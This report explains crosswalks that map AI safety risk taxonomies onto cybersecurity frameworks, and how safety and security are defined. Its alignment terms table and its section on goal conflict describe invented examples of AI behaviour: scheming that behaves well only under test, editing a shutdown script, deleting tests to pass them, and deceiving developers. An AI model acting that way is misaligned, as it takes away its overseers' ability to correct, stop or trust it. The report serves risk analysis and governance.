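# Crosswalks Mapping AI Safety Risk Taxonomies onto Cybersecurity Frameworks

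## What a crosswalk is and what it joins

A crosswalk is a table that links entries in one document to corresponding entries in another. Organisations use crosswalks mostly for compliance. For example, a hospital that meets one security standard can look up which requirements of a second standard it already meets and which still need work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance many American security teams follow, keeps a public catalogue of crosswalks.

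Several groups have built crosswalks for artificial intelligence (AI). These tables match risks that AI safety researchers have described, such as a model that misleads its developers or an agent that nobody can switch off, with entries from documents that security teams already use. Crosswalks appeal to companies that want to reuse their existing security team, budget and audit schedule for AI instead of starting a second programme. But security documents mostly assume an adversary, a person or group who intends to attack a system, while many AI safety risks involve a system that does something its makers did not want without any adversary.

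### Four kinds of document

The documents that people join in AI crosswalks differ in what a single entry is.

A risk taxonomy sorts the things that can go wrong with AI by harm or by cause. One example is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large database of risks. A governance framework lists activities for an organisation, such as keeping an inventory of AI systems, training staff and assigning responsibilities. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a governance framework. A threat catalogue lists what attackers do. MITRE ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A control catalogue lists safeguards an organisation can put in place. The standard American one is NIST's Special Publication 800-53 (SP 800-53). Few systems need every control in it, so NIST and others also write overlays, which select controls and adapt them for one kind of system.

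Four kinds of document could each have an entry about the theft of an AI model, and each entry would mean something different. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so whoever copies the weights has the model. A risk taxonomy might list the harm that follows when criminals gain a powerful tool. A governance framework would have management name someone responsible for the model's security. A threat catalogue would describe how the weights are copied, and a control catalogue would list limits on who may log in to the server that stores them.

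If the risk is an agent that blocks its own shutdown instead of a thief, the taxonomy and governance entries are both easy to write. The governance entry requires that somebody can switch the agent off. A control catalogue may well contain something useful, such as a restriction on what the agent can change on the server. A catalogue of attackers' actions has no obvious place for the event, because nobody attacked the system.

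### The alignment concepts

Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Most of the terms below name ways it can fail. The examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | An AI system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers or users did not intend | An assistant trained to please people praises a business plan that will ruin its user |
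| Goal conflict | Misalignment in which the system's own aims run against human goals or values | An agent bent on keeping its computing budget works against the managers who want to cut it |
| Specification gaming | A system satisfies the letter of an objective and defeats its purpose | A coding agent told to make failing tests pass deletes the tests |
| Reward hacking | Specification gaming during training | A model that earns points for high ratings learns to flatter the raters |
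| Deception | An AI system causes false beliefs about its actions or aims | An agent reports a safety check that it skipped |
| Scheming | Deception that hides the pursuit of the system's own goals | A model behaves well whenever it detects a test, so that its developers will release it unchanged |
| Resistance to shutdown | A system acts to keep people from stopping it | An agent edits the script that would switch it off |
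| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system | Copies of an agent run on servers that its owner cannot reach |
| Capability threshold | A level of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards | A developer promises tighter security once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon |

Specification gaming does not require goal conflict, since the coding agent may have no aim beyond passing the tests. Loss of control is a situation between people and a system, and misalignment is only one of its causes. An owner can also lose control of a perfectly obedient agent by losing the passwords to it.

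Some of these words already have another meaning in security. "Deception", for example, often refers to decoys that defenders set up to mislead intruders, rather than to a model lying to its developers.

### How people make and record a mapping

The method that NIST asks for comes from *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477; Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024). Scarfone and colleagues object that many existing tables record only that two entries are related. For example, if a table simply pairs a standard's "Identity Governance" requirement with the SP 800-53 control for account management, a reader cannot tell whether the two are equivalent, whether one is a prerequisite for the other, or whether they merely overlap.

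Under the NIST method, mappers first write down who will use the mapping and why, which types of entry it joins, which direction it runs in and how exhaustive it will be. They then choose a relationship style, a fixed vocabulary for the links, before going through pairs of entries and recording a relation for each, with a reason. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that other experts check a sample first, to catch one person's bias early. Mappers also choose the level of detail. SP 800-53 has 20 families, each with many controls, and some controls have enhancements. Mapping to families is quicker and easier than mapping to individual controls, but generally less useful. Mapping to every enhancement may take more time than the mappers have.

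Biologists had the same problem with their databases, where a wrong link between two disease terms can lead to a wrong diagnosis. Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)*, proposed a table format with up to 38 fields for each mapping. Four are required: the two entries, the relation between them, and the method that produced the match, which may be a text comparison, automated reasoning, a similarity algorithm, a human expert or a mixture. Optional fields include the mapping's author, reviewer and date, and the version of each source. The method field would matter for a word like "deception", because a text comparison could easily link an entry about a lying model to a control about decoys, a mistake that a person who had read both entries would not make.

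An entry with no row at all is harder to interpret. Matentzoglu and colleagues point out that the absence can mean either that the mapper rejected every candidate or that nobody looked. Mapping Commons, the community behind SSSOM, describes a placeholder for this case on its *Class* page for "NoTermFound". The mapper enters it in place of the missing counterpart and names the source that lacks one.

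NIST's own forms are cruder. *National OLIR Program* (2024), which gives instructions for submitting mappings to NIST's catalogue, calls the NIST publication the "focal document" and the other one the "reference document". The template has a line for every focal entry, which submitters leave blank if nothing matches. It has no line for unmatched reference entries, and submitters indicate that these exist only by answering "No" to a question about comprehensiveness. Readers can therefore see which parts of the NIST document lack a counterpart, but must identify the unmatched parts of the other document by elimination.

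Many of the blanks exist because checking every pair would take too long. Mapping Commons' *How to pick the right mapping predicates* estimates that a quick check of one mapping takes 10 to 100 seconds and a careful one takes 10 to 30 minutes. A list of 100 risks and a catalogue of 1,000 controls make 100,000 possible pairs, which would take one person about seven working weeks at ten seconds each, or about eight years at ten minutes each. Mappers therefore check only a shortlist of pairs. Scarfone and colleagues even advise them to record only the strongest direct relations, because tenuous ones would overwhelm the rest. Calling a risk "unmapped" therefore means only that the makers of one table linked it to nothing, not that no counterpart exists.

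### Vocabularies for the link

A widely used set of relations comes from the Simple Knowledge Organization System (SKOS), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for thesauri and classification schemes. The *SKOS Reference* lists five. Two concepts are an exact match if they are, with high confidence, interchangeable across a wide range of search applications, and a close match if they are interchangeable in some. In a broad match, the second concept is broader than the first, and in a narrow match it is narrower. A related match is a non-hierarchical association.

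If A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, then A exactly matches C. W3C deliberately does not extend this rule to close matches, so that small errors do not compound. This matters to anyone who maps a risk taxonomy to a threat catalogue and then the catalogue to a list of controls, because a control reached through two close matches may have little to do with the original risk.

Mapping Commons gives stricter practical advice. It recommends avoiding "close" because it is hazy, using "broad" and "narrow" only for concepts of the same category, and using "related" for analogues of different categories, like an apple and an apple tree. Harms, activities, attacks and safeguards are different categories in this sense, so under this advice most links between the four kinds of document can be "related" at best.

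Scarfone and colleagues take another route and define four relationship styles, with room for custom ones:

- A concept crosswalk records bare pairs. (Everyday usage is wider, and people call almost any mapping table a crosswalk.)
- A supportive mapping records that one entry helps to achieve another. The mapper can add whether the help is one example among several possible ways, an integral part, or something that must come first. Other available values are identical, equivalent, contrary and no relationship.
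- A structural mapping records parents and children in a hierarchy, usually within one document.
- A set theory mapping compares the content of two entries.

The supportive style suits a link from a safeguard to the outcome it serves, but threats fit less well. Scarfone and colleagues say their approach does not cover, for example, mapping a technology's components to threats and countermeasures that NIST has catalogued.

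Set theory mapping treats each entry as a set of ideas and compares two such sets, *f* and *r*. They are equal if they have the same content, even if the wording differs. *f* is a subset of *r* if *r* contains everything in *f* and more, and a superset if *f* contains everything in *r* and more. They intersect if they share some content but each also has content the other lacks. If they share nothing, there is no relationship.

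The mapper must also state a rationale, which determines what "content" means. The comparison can be syntactic (of the wording), semantic (of the meaning) or functional (of the results of carrying out the two entries). The choice can change the result. Scarfone and colleagues compare two NIST requirements on managing credentials that have almost identical wording, except that one uses "users" and the other "individuals". The requirements intersect syntactically but are equal semantically, provided that the two words mean the same in their respective documents.

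SKOS and set theory line up only in part:

| Situation | SKOS | Set theory | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B have the same content | Exact match | Equal | "Poisoned training data" in two threat catalogues |
| B contains A and more | Broad match | Subset of | "Theft of model weights" and "data theft" |
| A contains B and more | Narrow match | Superset of | "Data theft" and "theft of model weights" |
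| A and B overlap in part | No dedicated relation | Intersects with | "Deception by an AI system" and "falsified records" |
| A and B differ in category but belong together | Related match | No relationship, if the content does not overlap | "Theft of model weights" and "limits on log-ins" |

The bottom row is the difficult case for AI crosswalks. A mapper using strict set theory would omit a harm and the safeguard against it because the two have nothing in common, while a mapper using SKOS or NIST's supportive style would include the pair.

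### One row from a working crosswalk

The Secure Controls Framework (SCF) is a control catalogue from a private company, which maps it to dozens of laws and standards. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) for the NIST AI RMF contains this row:

| Focal entry | Rationale | Relationship | SCF control | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANAGE 2.4 | Functional | Equal | AAT-15.2 | 10 |

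MANAGE 2.4 is the part of NIST's framework about switching off AI systems whose performance or outcomes do not fit their intended use. Mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate these systems should be "in place and applied", and people should know their responsibilities for doing so. AAT-15.2 covers the same situation but requires less, because the organisation must only define the criteria for deactivation and the party responsible for it.

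"Equal" overstates the match between AAT-15.2 and MANAGE 2.4 under a functional rationale, which compares the results of carrying out each entry. Carrying out AAT-15.2 gives an organisation written criteria and a named responsible party. Carrying out MANAGE 2.4 also gives it a working way to turn the system off, which is what matters most if the system resists shutdown. "Superset of" would fit the two texts better, or "intersects with" if one counts the written criteria, which NIST does not explicitly require. The mapper gave no reason for choosing "equal" in the row's notes column, which is empty.

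MANAGE 2.4 has four more rows, where it "intersects with" controls on accountability (strength 8), incident response operations (3), incident handling (5) and risk response (8). Incident handling includes containment, so that control may cover some of what AAT-15.2 lacks, but a reader who stops at the "equal, 10" row would not see it.

The Secure Controls Framework and NIST score the strength of a relationship on different scales. In *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)*, the scoring guide on the Secure Controls Framework company's website, 1 means a nominal relationship, 5 a moderately strong one and 10 a strong one. A pair normally gets a 10 if the two entries are equal or the focal entry is a subset of the control. NIST's scale runs from 0 to 10 and reserves the 10 for "equal". A subset, superset or intersection gets 7 to 9 if the entries are much more similar than dissimilar, 4 to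 6 if they are about as similar as dissimilar, and 1 to 3 if they are mostly dissimilar. NIST prescribes no method for choosing the number beyond expert judgment.

So a 10 from SCF can mean that a control is broad enough to contain the NIST entry, even if the two are not much alike. The same crosswalk gives a 10 to the link between GOVERN 1.2, on building the characteristics of trustworthy AI into an organisation's policies, and a control on development and acquisition strategies, contract tools and procurement methods. It records GOVERN 1.2 as a subset of that control, but a control on purchasing does not seem broad enough to contain all the characteristics of trustworthy AI.

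Strength also differs from confidence. Mapping Commons' *SSSOM Official Data Model Documentation* defines confidence as the probability, from 0 to 1, that a match is correct. A mapper who is quite sure that two entries overlap only slightly would record high confidence and low strength. The SCF table has no confidence column.

The direction of a mapping also needs checking, because "subset of" can have opposite meanings in two tables. The chart in the Secure Controls Framework's (SCF) *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* starts from the focal entry, so "subset of" means that the law or framework fits inside the SCF control. NIST's submission instructions use the opposite order, comparing the reference entry with the focal one.

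### Counting coverage

Makers of crosswalks often report the percentage of a list that a framework covers. This is the number of entries with at least one qualifying link, divided by the total number of entries in the list. The result depends on which links qualify and which list supplies the denominator.

The two lists here are invented for the purpose.

| List A: safety risks | List B: security threats |
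|---|---|
| A1 Theft of model weights | B1 Theft of confidential files |
| A2 Users talk a model into breaking its rules | B2 Jailbreaking (the usual name for the same thing) |
| A3 Specification gaming | B3 Misuse of legitimate access by an insider, human or software |
| A4 Deception of developers | B4 Poisoned training data |
| A5 Resistance to shutdown | B5 Flooding a service with requests |

A mapper who uses set theory finds five links. A1 is a subset of B1 because weights are one kind of confidential file. A2 equals B2. A1 intersects with B3 because an insider might copy the weights. A4 and A5 also intersect with B3 because an agent might use its access to falsify a report or to disable the off switch. A3, B4 and B5 have no links.

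Under a strict rule, an entry counts only if it equals an entry in the other list or is a subset of one. A1 and A2 pass, so 2 of 5 count. In the other direction, only B2 passes. B1 fails because it is broader than A1. It also includes stolen payroll files, which a safety team does nothing about when it deals with stolen weights. Under a loose rule, an entry counts if it has any relation to an entry in the other list.

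| Rule | Coverage of list A by list B | Coverage of list B by list A |
|---|---|---|
| Equal or subset | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Any relation | 4 of 5 (80%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

The same five links thus support any figure from 20% to 80%. A mapper who records bare pairs could also link A3 to B4, reasoning that corrupted examples might teach a model to game its objective, and this would raise coverage of list A to 100%. The two entries are related as cause and effect and share no content, but a bare crosswalk has no column to record this difference.

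The strict rule scores each pair of risk and control separately, so a risk that three controls would handle only in combination scores zero. The strict figure for list A is still the better guide for a company that wants to know whether its security programme already covers the safety risks. That figure includes only theft and jailbreaking, the two risks that involve an adversary. The alignment concepts are counted only if partial overlap with insider misuse is accepted, and some are not counted even then.

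In a real table, one word can decide whether an entry counts as covered under the strict rule. MANAGE 2.4, the entry on switching AI systems off, counts only because its link to AAT-15.2 is labeled "equal"; all its other links are intersections. If that label were "superset of", the strict count would exclude MANAGE 2.4, while the loose count would stay the same.

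## How glossaries and laws define AI safety and AI security

A mapper has to work out what the terms in both documents mean before calling two entries "equal". "Safety" and "security" are the hardest to interpret. Some writers treat deliberate misuse of AI as a safety problem and others as a security problem. The European Union's AI Act and California's law on the most advanced models use "safety" and "cybersecurity" without defining either.

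### The definitions side by side

NIST's AI RMF lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and it borrows its wording for "safe" from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 vocabulary. The International AI Safety Report, which an expert panel chaired by Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments, defines both safety and security. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) quote the report's definitions and propose their own because they find that researchers and policymakers use the two terms inconsistently. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) takes definitions from system safety engineering, which looks for hazards in machines such as self-driving cars.

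| Source | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF (2023) | Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | The system keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use |
| International AI Safety Report (2025) | Includes keeping AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" | Resilience to "technical interference", such as cyberattacks or leaks |
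| Lin and colleagues | The system avoids unintended harmful outcomes | The system withstands intentional attacks |
| Khlaaf | The system does not harm its surroundings | The surroundings, often an adversary, do not harm the system |
| EU AI Act (2024) | No definition | No definition |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | No definition | No definition |

NIST's definition of "safe" covers outcomes, whatever their cause. A hospital system that gives a patient the wrong dose is unsafe whether a programmer made a mistake or an intruder changed the records. The definition of "secure" is based on three properties that security teams have used for decades: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers with data or software) and availability (the service keeps running).

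Glossaries can define the same word differently. For NIST, a resilient system can withstand unexpected events. ISO/IEC 22989, an international glossary of AI terms, defines resilience as the ability to recover quickly after an incident. A system that stays up during a power cut is resilient in NIST's sense, but the ISO/IEC definition doesn't clearly apply because the system has nothing to recover from. A careful mapper would record the relationship between the two definitions as "intersects with".

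The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, regulates safety and cybersecurity at length. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, and names poisoned training data as one such attack. Recital 115, a part of the preamble that deals with the most powerful general-purpose models, also lists accidental leakage of a model as a cybersecurity matter, even though this can happen without an attacker.

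In SB 53, California's lawmakers defined the phrase "critical safety incident" instead of "safety". It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, if death or injury results
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a model's help with a biological weapon
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

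Theft of model weights is the standard example of a security problem, but here it counts as a safety incident, as does deception by the model. A mapper who reads only the label "safety incident" could easily send all four to the wrong team.

### Accidents and attacks

Lin and colleagues want to end this confusion by sorting risks according to intent. AI safety deals with harm that nobody meant to cause, which can come from bugs, biased training data, unfamiliar conditions or misaligned objectives. AI security deals with deliberate attacks, and an attack has three elements: an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit. The asset may be the model, its training data, the computers it runs on or the job it does. The adversary may be a hacker, a criminal organisation, a state or a malicious insider.

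They distinguish safety from security by intent because accidents and attacks call for different tools. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message that noise on the line may corrupt. She attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and Bob repeats the calculation to see whether the numbers match. The checksum fails against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and calculates a new checksum for it. Alice instead needs a message authentication code, which nobody can calculate without a secret key that only she and Bob have.

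The argument works less well for scheming than for messages. A model that recognises a test and behaves well until it ends is more like Eve than like noise. Running the same test a thousand times would probably reveal a random fault, but it might never reveal the scheming. Lin and colleagues put misaligned objectives under safety because no person intends the harm. But by their own reasoning about tools, a scheming model needs the methods people use against an adversary.

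Lin and colleagues also explain how "AI safety" came to have such a broad meaning. From the mid-2000s, people worried about very powerful future AI used "safety" to mean protecting humanity from such systems. Later machine learning research focused on accidents and treated security as a separate but related field. As AI spread, some kept "AI safety" as an umbrella term for nearly every harm, including disinformation and cyberattacks by people using AI. Lin and colleagues accept that the broad sense can be useful in public debate. Anyone mapping a risk taxonomy with "AI safety" in its title needs to check which sense its makers meant, because the broad one includes risks that security teams already handle.

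Even when safety and security are clearly defined, a failure of one can cause a failure of the other. An attacker who hijacks a self-driving car can make it crash, and a poorly aligned model that trusts its inputs too readily is easier to manipulate. Safety and security measures can also conflict. Greater transparency helps developers find faults but may show attackers the weak points, and training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. A crosswalk that records only whether a safeguard is relevant to a risk would hide such conflicts. NIST's supportive style does include the value "contrary" for entries that work against each other.

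### Alignment and safety

Khlaaf, writing for the security company Trail of Bits, separates safety from security by the direction of the harm. Security teams protect a system from its surroundings with threat modelling, which means working out how someone might attack it. Khlaaf considers safety methods more appropriate for finding the harms a model does to others. This is a serious objection to AI crosswalks that try to match those harms to entries in a list of attacks on models because, if Khlaaf is right, the list was made for the opposite purpose.

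Khlaaf also objects that AI developers confuse alignment with safety. Engineers call a statement of what a system should do a system requirement. They then work out separately what harm the system could cause while it meets that requirement, or while it tries and fails. Khlaaf gives an example from automated driving:

| Type | What it demands of the car |
|---|---|
| System requirement | Get into the appropriate lane for a coming turn |
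| Safety requirement | Do not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared |

Khlaaf classes alignment as a system requirement because it concerns what people want from the system. A car that always reaches the right lane does what its makers intended, but it may still force other cars off the road. Developers who treat a system as safe because it does what they intended have not asked whom the intention itself might hurt. A phone tracker that works exactly as a stalker wishes is aligned with its user but not safe for the person being followed.

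Khlaaf concludes that alignment should not count as a subset of safety. In the language of set theory mapping, the two would then intersect at most. Alignment researchers could reply that they mean human values in general, not the wishes of one customer. Khlaaf answers that systems built to well-meant specifications still cause unforeseen harm, so somebody has to assess the risks anyway. That seems right, but alignment remains just as necessary, because a safety requirement does little good if the system hides its violations.

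In a crosswalk, "alignment" and "safety" entries therefore need separate checks. A company might have good evidence that its agent follows instructions but no assessment of how those instructions could affect outsiders. Linking both entries to the same control would hide the missing assessment.

Writers on AI also often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. Khlaaf defines a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm. A risk is a hazard together with an estimate of its severity and probability. In security, a threat is an event that could affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a language model that produces text biased against certain groups is a hazard. It becomes a risk when an assessor rates its severity as "critical" and its likelihood as "occasional" (between one in a thousand and one in ten). By these definitions, "deception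 of developers" is a hazard, and it becomes a risk only when someone estimates its severity and probability.

### Three hard cases

Lin and colleagues' intent test and Khlaaf's direction test give the same answer in simple cases, such as when a thief copies a company's model. When a model's own behaviour is part of the problem, the tests give different answers or classify the case as both safety and security.

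| Case | Sorted by intent | Sorted by direction |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data makes a model misaligned | Security for the attack, safety for the misaligned behaviour | Security while the data corrupt the model, safety once the model harms others |
| A model breaks into a system and no person planned it | Safety, unless the model itself counts as an adversary | Safety for the model's operator, security for the victim |
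| A user jailbreaks a model | Security if the user is hostile, safety if not | Security for the manipulation, safety for any harm that follows |

Suppose an attacker poisons a model's training data with examples that make the finished model lie to its users. Lin and colleagues list poisoning as an attack and misaligned objectives as a safety concern, so both the security and safety labels apply. But a developer who catches the model lying may not know whether somebody poisoned the data or the data were just bad. The intent test can't be applied until an investigation finds the attacker. In either case, the developer has much the same work of finding the harmful examples, retraining the model and testing it again.

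An AI agent sent to fetch a file might find that the server requires a password, guess it and log in. Lin and colleagues name only people and organisations as adversaries, so by their definitions the agent's operator has a safety failure. The server's owner, however, has an intrusion, and its log may look just like that of a human intrusion. Sorting by direction works better here because it gives both parties an answer without anyone having to decide whether a model can have intentions.

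Definitions differ on whether a jailbreak is a safety or a security problem. Lin and colleagues class it as a security problem when an attacker gets a model past its safety filters to produce malicious code. NIST's definition of "secure" also fits, since it covers unauthorised use as well as unauthorised access. But the International AI Safety Report puts nefarious use under safety. A user may also weaken a model's adherence to its rules over a long conversation without trying to. Lin and colleagues would call any resulting harm a safety failure because the use was not hostile, even though the model's outputs could be identical to those in the attack.

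A crosswalk that allows only one category per entry forces the mapper to record either the cause or the effect. Two links per entry would capture both.

### One word or two

Definitions become harder to compare across languages. NIST lists two crosswalks from Japan's AI Safety Institute on its *Crosswalk Documents* page, both comparing the AI RMF with Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. The institute and NIST compared terminology first, in April 2024, and concepts five months later. This order is sensible because people who disagree about what the terms mean will also disagree about how the documents correspond.

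The distinction between safety and security is fairly easy to make in Japanese. The Japanese guidelines have separate principles for safety (*anzensei*) and security (*sekyuriti*, a loanword from English). The AI RMF also separates the two, although it pairs "secure" with "resilient". NIST warns that a crosswalk's presence on its page does not mean that either of the mapped documents covers everything in the other.

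Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Adding a modifier can narrow its meaning, as in *wangluo anquan* (literally "network *anquan*"), the usual term for cybersecurity. But *rengong zhineng anquan* ("AI *anquan*") can mean AI safety, AI security or both, so a translator into English has to choose. The official translation of China's AI Safety Governance Framework uses "safety", although the framework's risk categories also include attacks on models. A crosswalk based on the wording of the English version therefore partly reflects the translator's choices.

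### From "artificial" to "super"

The US government has changed its name for AI. According to a timeline in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026), President Donald Trump complained about the word "artificial" in July 2025 and suggested "supreme intelligence" that December. On September 22, 2026, he told the United Nations General Assembly that all American documents would switch to "Super Intelligence". Executive Order 14434 followed a week later and requires the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", as far as the law permits. Under the order, as Hendrix quotes it, the executive branch also "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting.

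The order changes less than this suggests. It applies to new correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording unless somebody amends them, as the law firm Wiley Rein (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. The order also defines SI using the existing definition of AI in federal law, so the term includes spam filters and any other "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people.

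In August 2026, the menu above a news item from NIST (2026) listed "Artificial intelligence" as a topic. By September 30, the day after the order, NIST had retitled its main page on the subject, first published in 2017, as *Super intelligence*. The page still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. Wiley Rein also quotes a NIST statement announcing that the institute was updating its communications to include the new term.

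Other agencies use both terms. The Department of Energy announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, but half of the 12 projects it listed for one of its offices have "AI" in their names or descriptions, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it.

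Congress is supposed to provide a permanent definition. According to *AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026), the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to submit proposed legislative language, so the deadline was November 28. On December 6, Giella still gave the borrowed definition for the new term. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, expects Congress to reserve "SI" for models that have reached, or nearly reached, superintelligence in the older sense.

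Sanders and Casar use that older sense in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Their bill would ban AI systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from advanced systems, including the ability to subvert shutdown commands. The bill was not a response to the renaming order, which Trump signed six days after Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) appeared on September 23.

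A mapper who matches terms by their wording would now get two important pairs wrong:

| Terms | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Artificial intelligence" in federal law and "Super Intelligence" in the order | Different | Equal |
| "Super Intelligence" in the order and "artificial superintelligence" in the bill | Similar | The order's term is far broader |

The mistake in the second row would be worse, because someone could read a federal rule for all SI as covering only superhuman systems and conclude that it does not apply to a company's chatbot.

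Comparing definitions instead of names avoids both errors. For example, *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the National Institutes of Health, reprints the legal definition of AI but replaces "Artificial" with "[Super]". A program that compared the two definitions would find them almost identical.

The match may not last. Dickey warns that organisations must manage two vocabularies that can refer to the same systems in some settings but not in every legal context. If Congress adopts a different definition of SI, a link that was "equal" in October 2026 could become "subset of" or "intersects with" even though both names stay the same. The mapper would need to have recorded which version of each definition the link used.

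## The MIT AI Risk Repository set against MITRE ATLAS

A crosswalk from a risk taxonomy to a threat catalogue should show a security team which attacks could cause each risk and which safeguards would help. PromptRiskDB, a small website, attempts this for the MIT AI Risk Repository and MITRE ATLAS. It lists dozens of attacks and safeguards for prompt injection, in which someone inserts their own instructions into the text that a model reads, but none for several entries about AI systems with goals of their own.

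### How researchers built the repository

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected risks that others had already described. They worried that writers on AI used one word for different risks and different words for the same risk. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

An April 2024 search for classifications of AI risks in an index of academic papers and seven preprint servers, together with citation searches and expert suggestions, produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened 7,945 of them, using software that put the records most likely to be relevant first, and stopped when it no longer turned up anything relevant. The MIT AI Risk Repository includes the 43 documents that met its criteria. Each had to propose its own classification, in English, and cover more than one sector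 and more than one category of risk. A paper about scheming alone would not normally qualify, however important.

The first version of the repository, from August 2024, had about 770 risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). Version 4, from December 2025, has more than twice as many, with 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Each "risk" is a category or subcategory as its original authors worded it, so the same idea can appear in many rows.

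A single reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way. They also did not record how likely or severe each risk is, so the number of rows about a risk shows only how often people write about it.

### Two ways of sorting

The repository sorts each risk by cause and by type of harm. One of the three parts of the causal coding is intent, and a risk is coded "intentional" when the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal.

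| Question | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|
| Who caused it? | AI system 42%, human 38%, other or unclear 20% |
| With what intent? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, unspecified 30% |
| When? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, both or unspecified 25% |

The most common combination is an intentional human act after deployment, at 18% of risks. Intentional human acts at any stage make up about 23%, which is a rough estimate of how much of the repository a list of attacks could match well. The true share is probably lower, because the 23% includes using AI to spread disinformation, which is not an attack on an AI system.

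To classify types of harm, Slattery and colleagues started from a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks and revised it until it fitted their data. Failures of AI system safety and attacks on AI systems were among the most common risks that the older taxonomy did not cover. The revised taxonomy has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
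| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 14% | 70% |
| 2. Privacy and security | 13% | 67% |
| 3. Misinformation | 5% | 47% |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 73% |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | 7% | 52% |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 19% | 77% |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 78% |

Many risks belong to more than one domain, but the reviewers assigned each risk only to its most relevant subdomain. Someone who searches a single subdomain when building a crosswalk will therefore miss related risks in other subdomains.

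### Goal conflict and dangerous capabilities

Most of the alignment concepts are in two subdomains of domain 7.

Subdomain 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", covers systems that act against ethical standards or against human goals or values, especially those of their designers or users. People may introduce this behaviour during development, for example through reward hacking or goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. The system may then use manipulation, deception or situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and whether anyone is watching) to seek power, spread copies of itself or pursue other goals.

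A longer description in the paper's supplement adds resistance to shutdown and explains how the dangerous behaviours could combine. A system with situational awareness could recognise when nobody is monitoring it, and it could deceive users about its aims. It could also persuade or coerce people into giving it resources, then use these to improve and copy itself, which would make it harder to stop.

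Subdomain 7.2 is "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". It lists abilities that could help to cause mass harm:

- deception
- developing and acquiring weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- cyber-offence
- AI development
- situational awareness
- self-proliferation

Developers may build these abilities in on purpose, or the abilities may emerge unexpectedly in training. A system may also get them from tools or users. The harm can come from malicious people, a misaligned system or a malfunction. In one scenario, a system merely having these abilities is enough for people to lose control of it.

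Of the 74 documents, 49% mention a risk in subdomain 7.1, on goal conflict, which holds 7% of all risks, and 26% mention one in 7.2, which holds 5%. Subdomain 2.2, on security vulnerabilities and attacks, appears in 34% of documents, so goal conflict is a more common topic in this literature than attacks on AI systems. But Slattery and colleagues found no risk in either 7.1 or 7.2 in three documents from organisations that security teams follow: a 2024 NIST document, a 2025 list from IBM (which has published its own mapping of the repository) and a 2024 MITRE report on chatbot incidents.

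Subdomain 7.1 includes goal conflict, reward hacking, scheming and resistance to shutdown, so a link to it does not show which of these a safeguard addresses. Deception appears as a behaviour in 7.1 and as an ability in 7.2, while 3.1 covers falsehoods that a model produces inadvertently.

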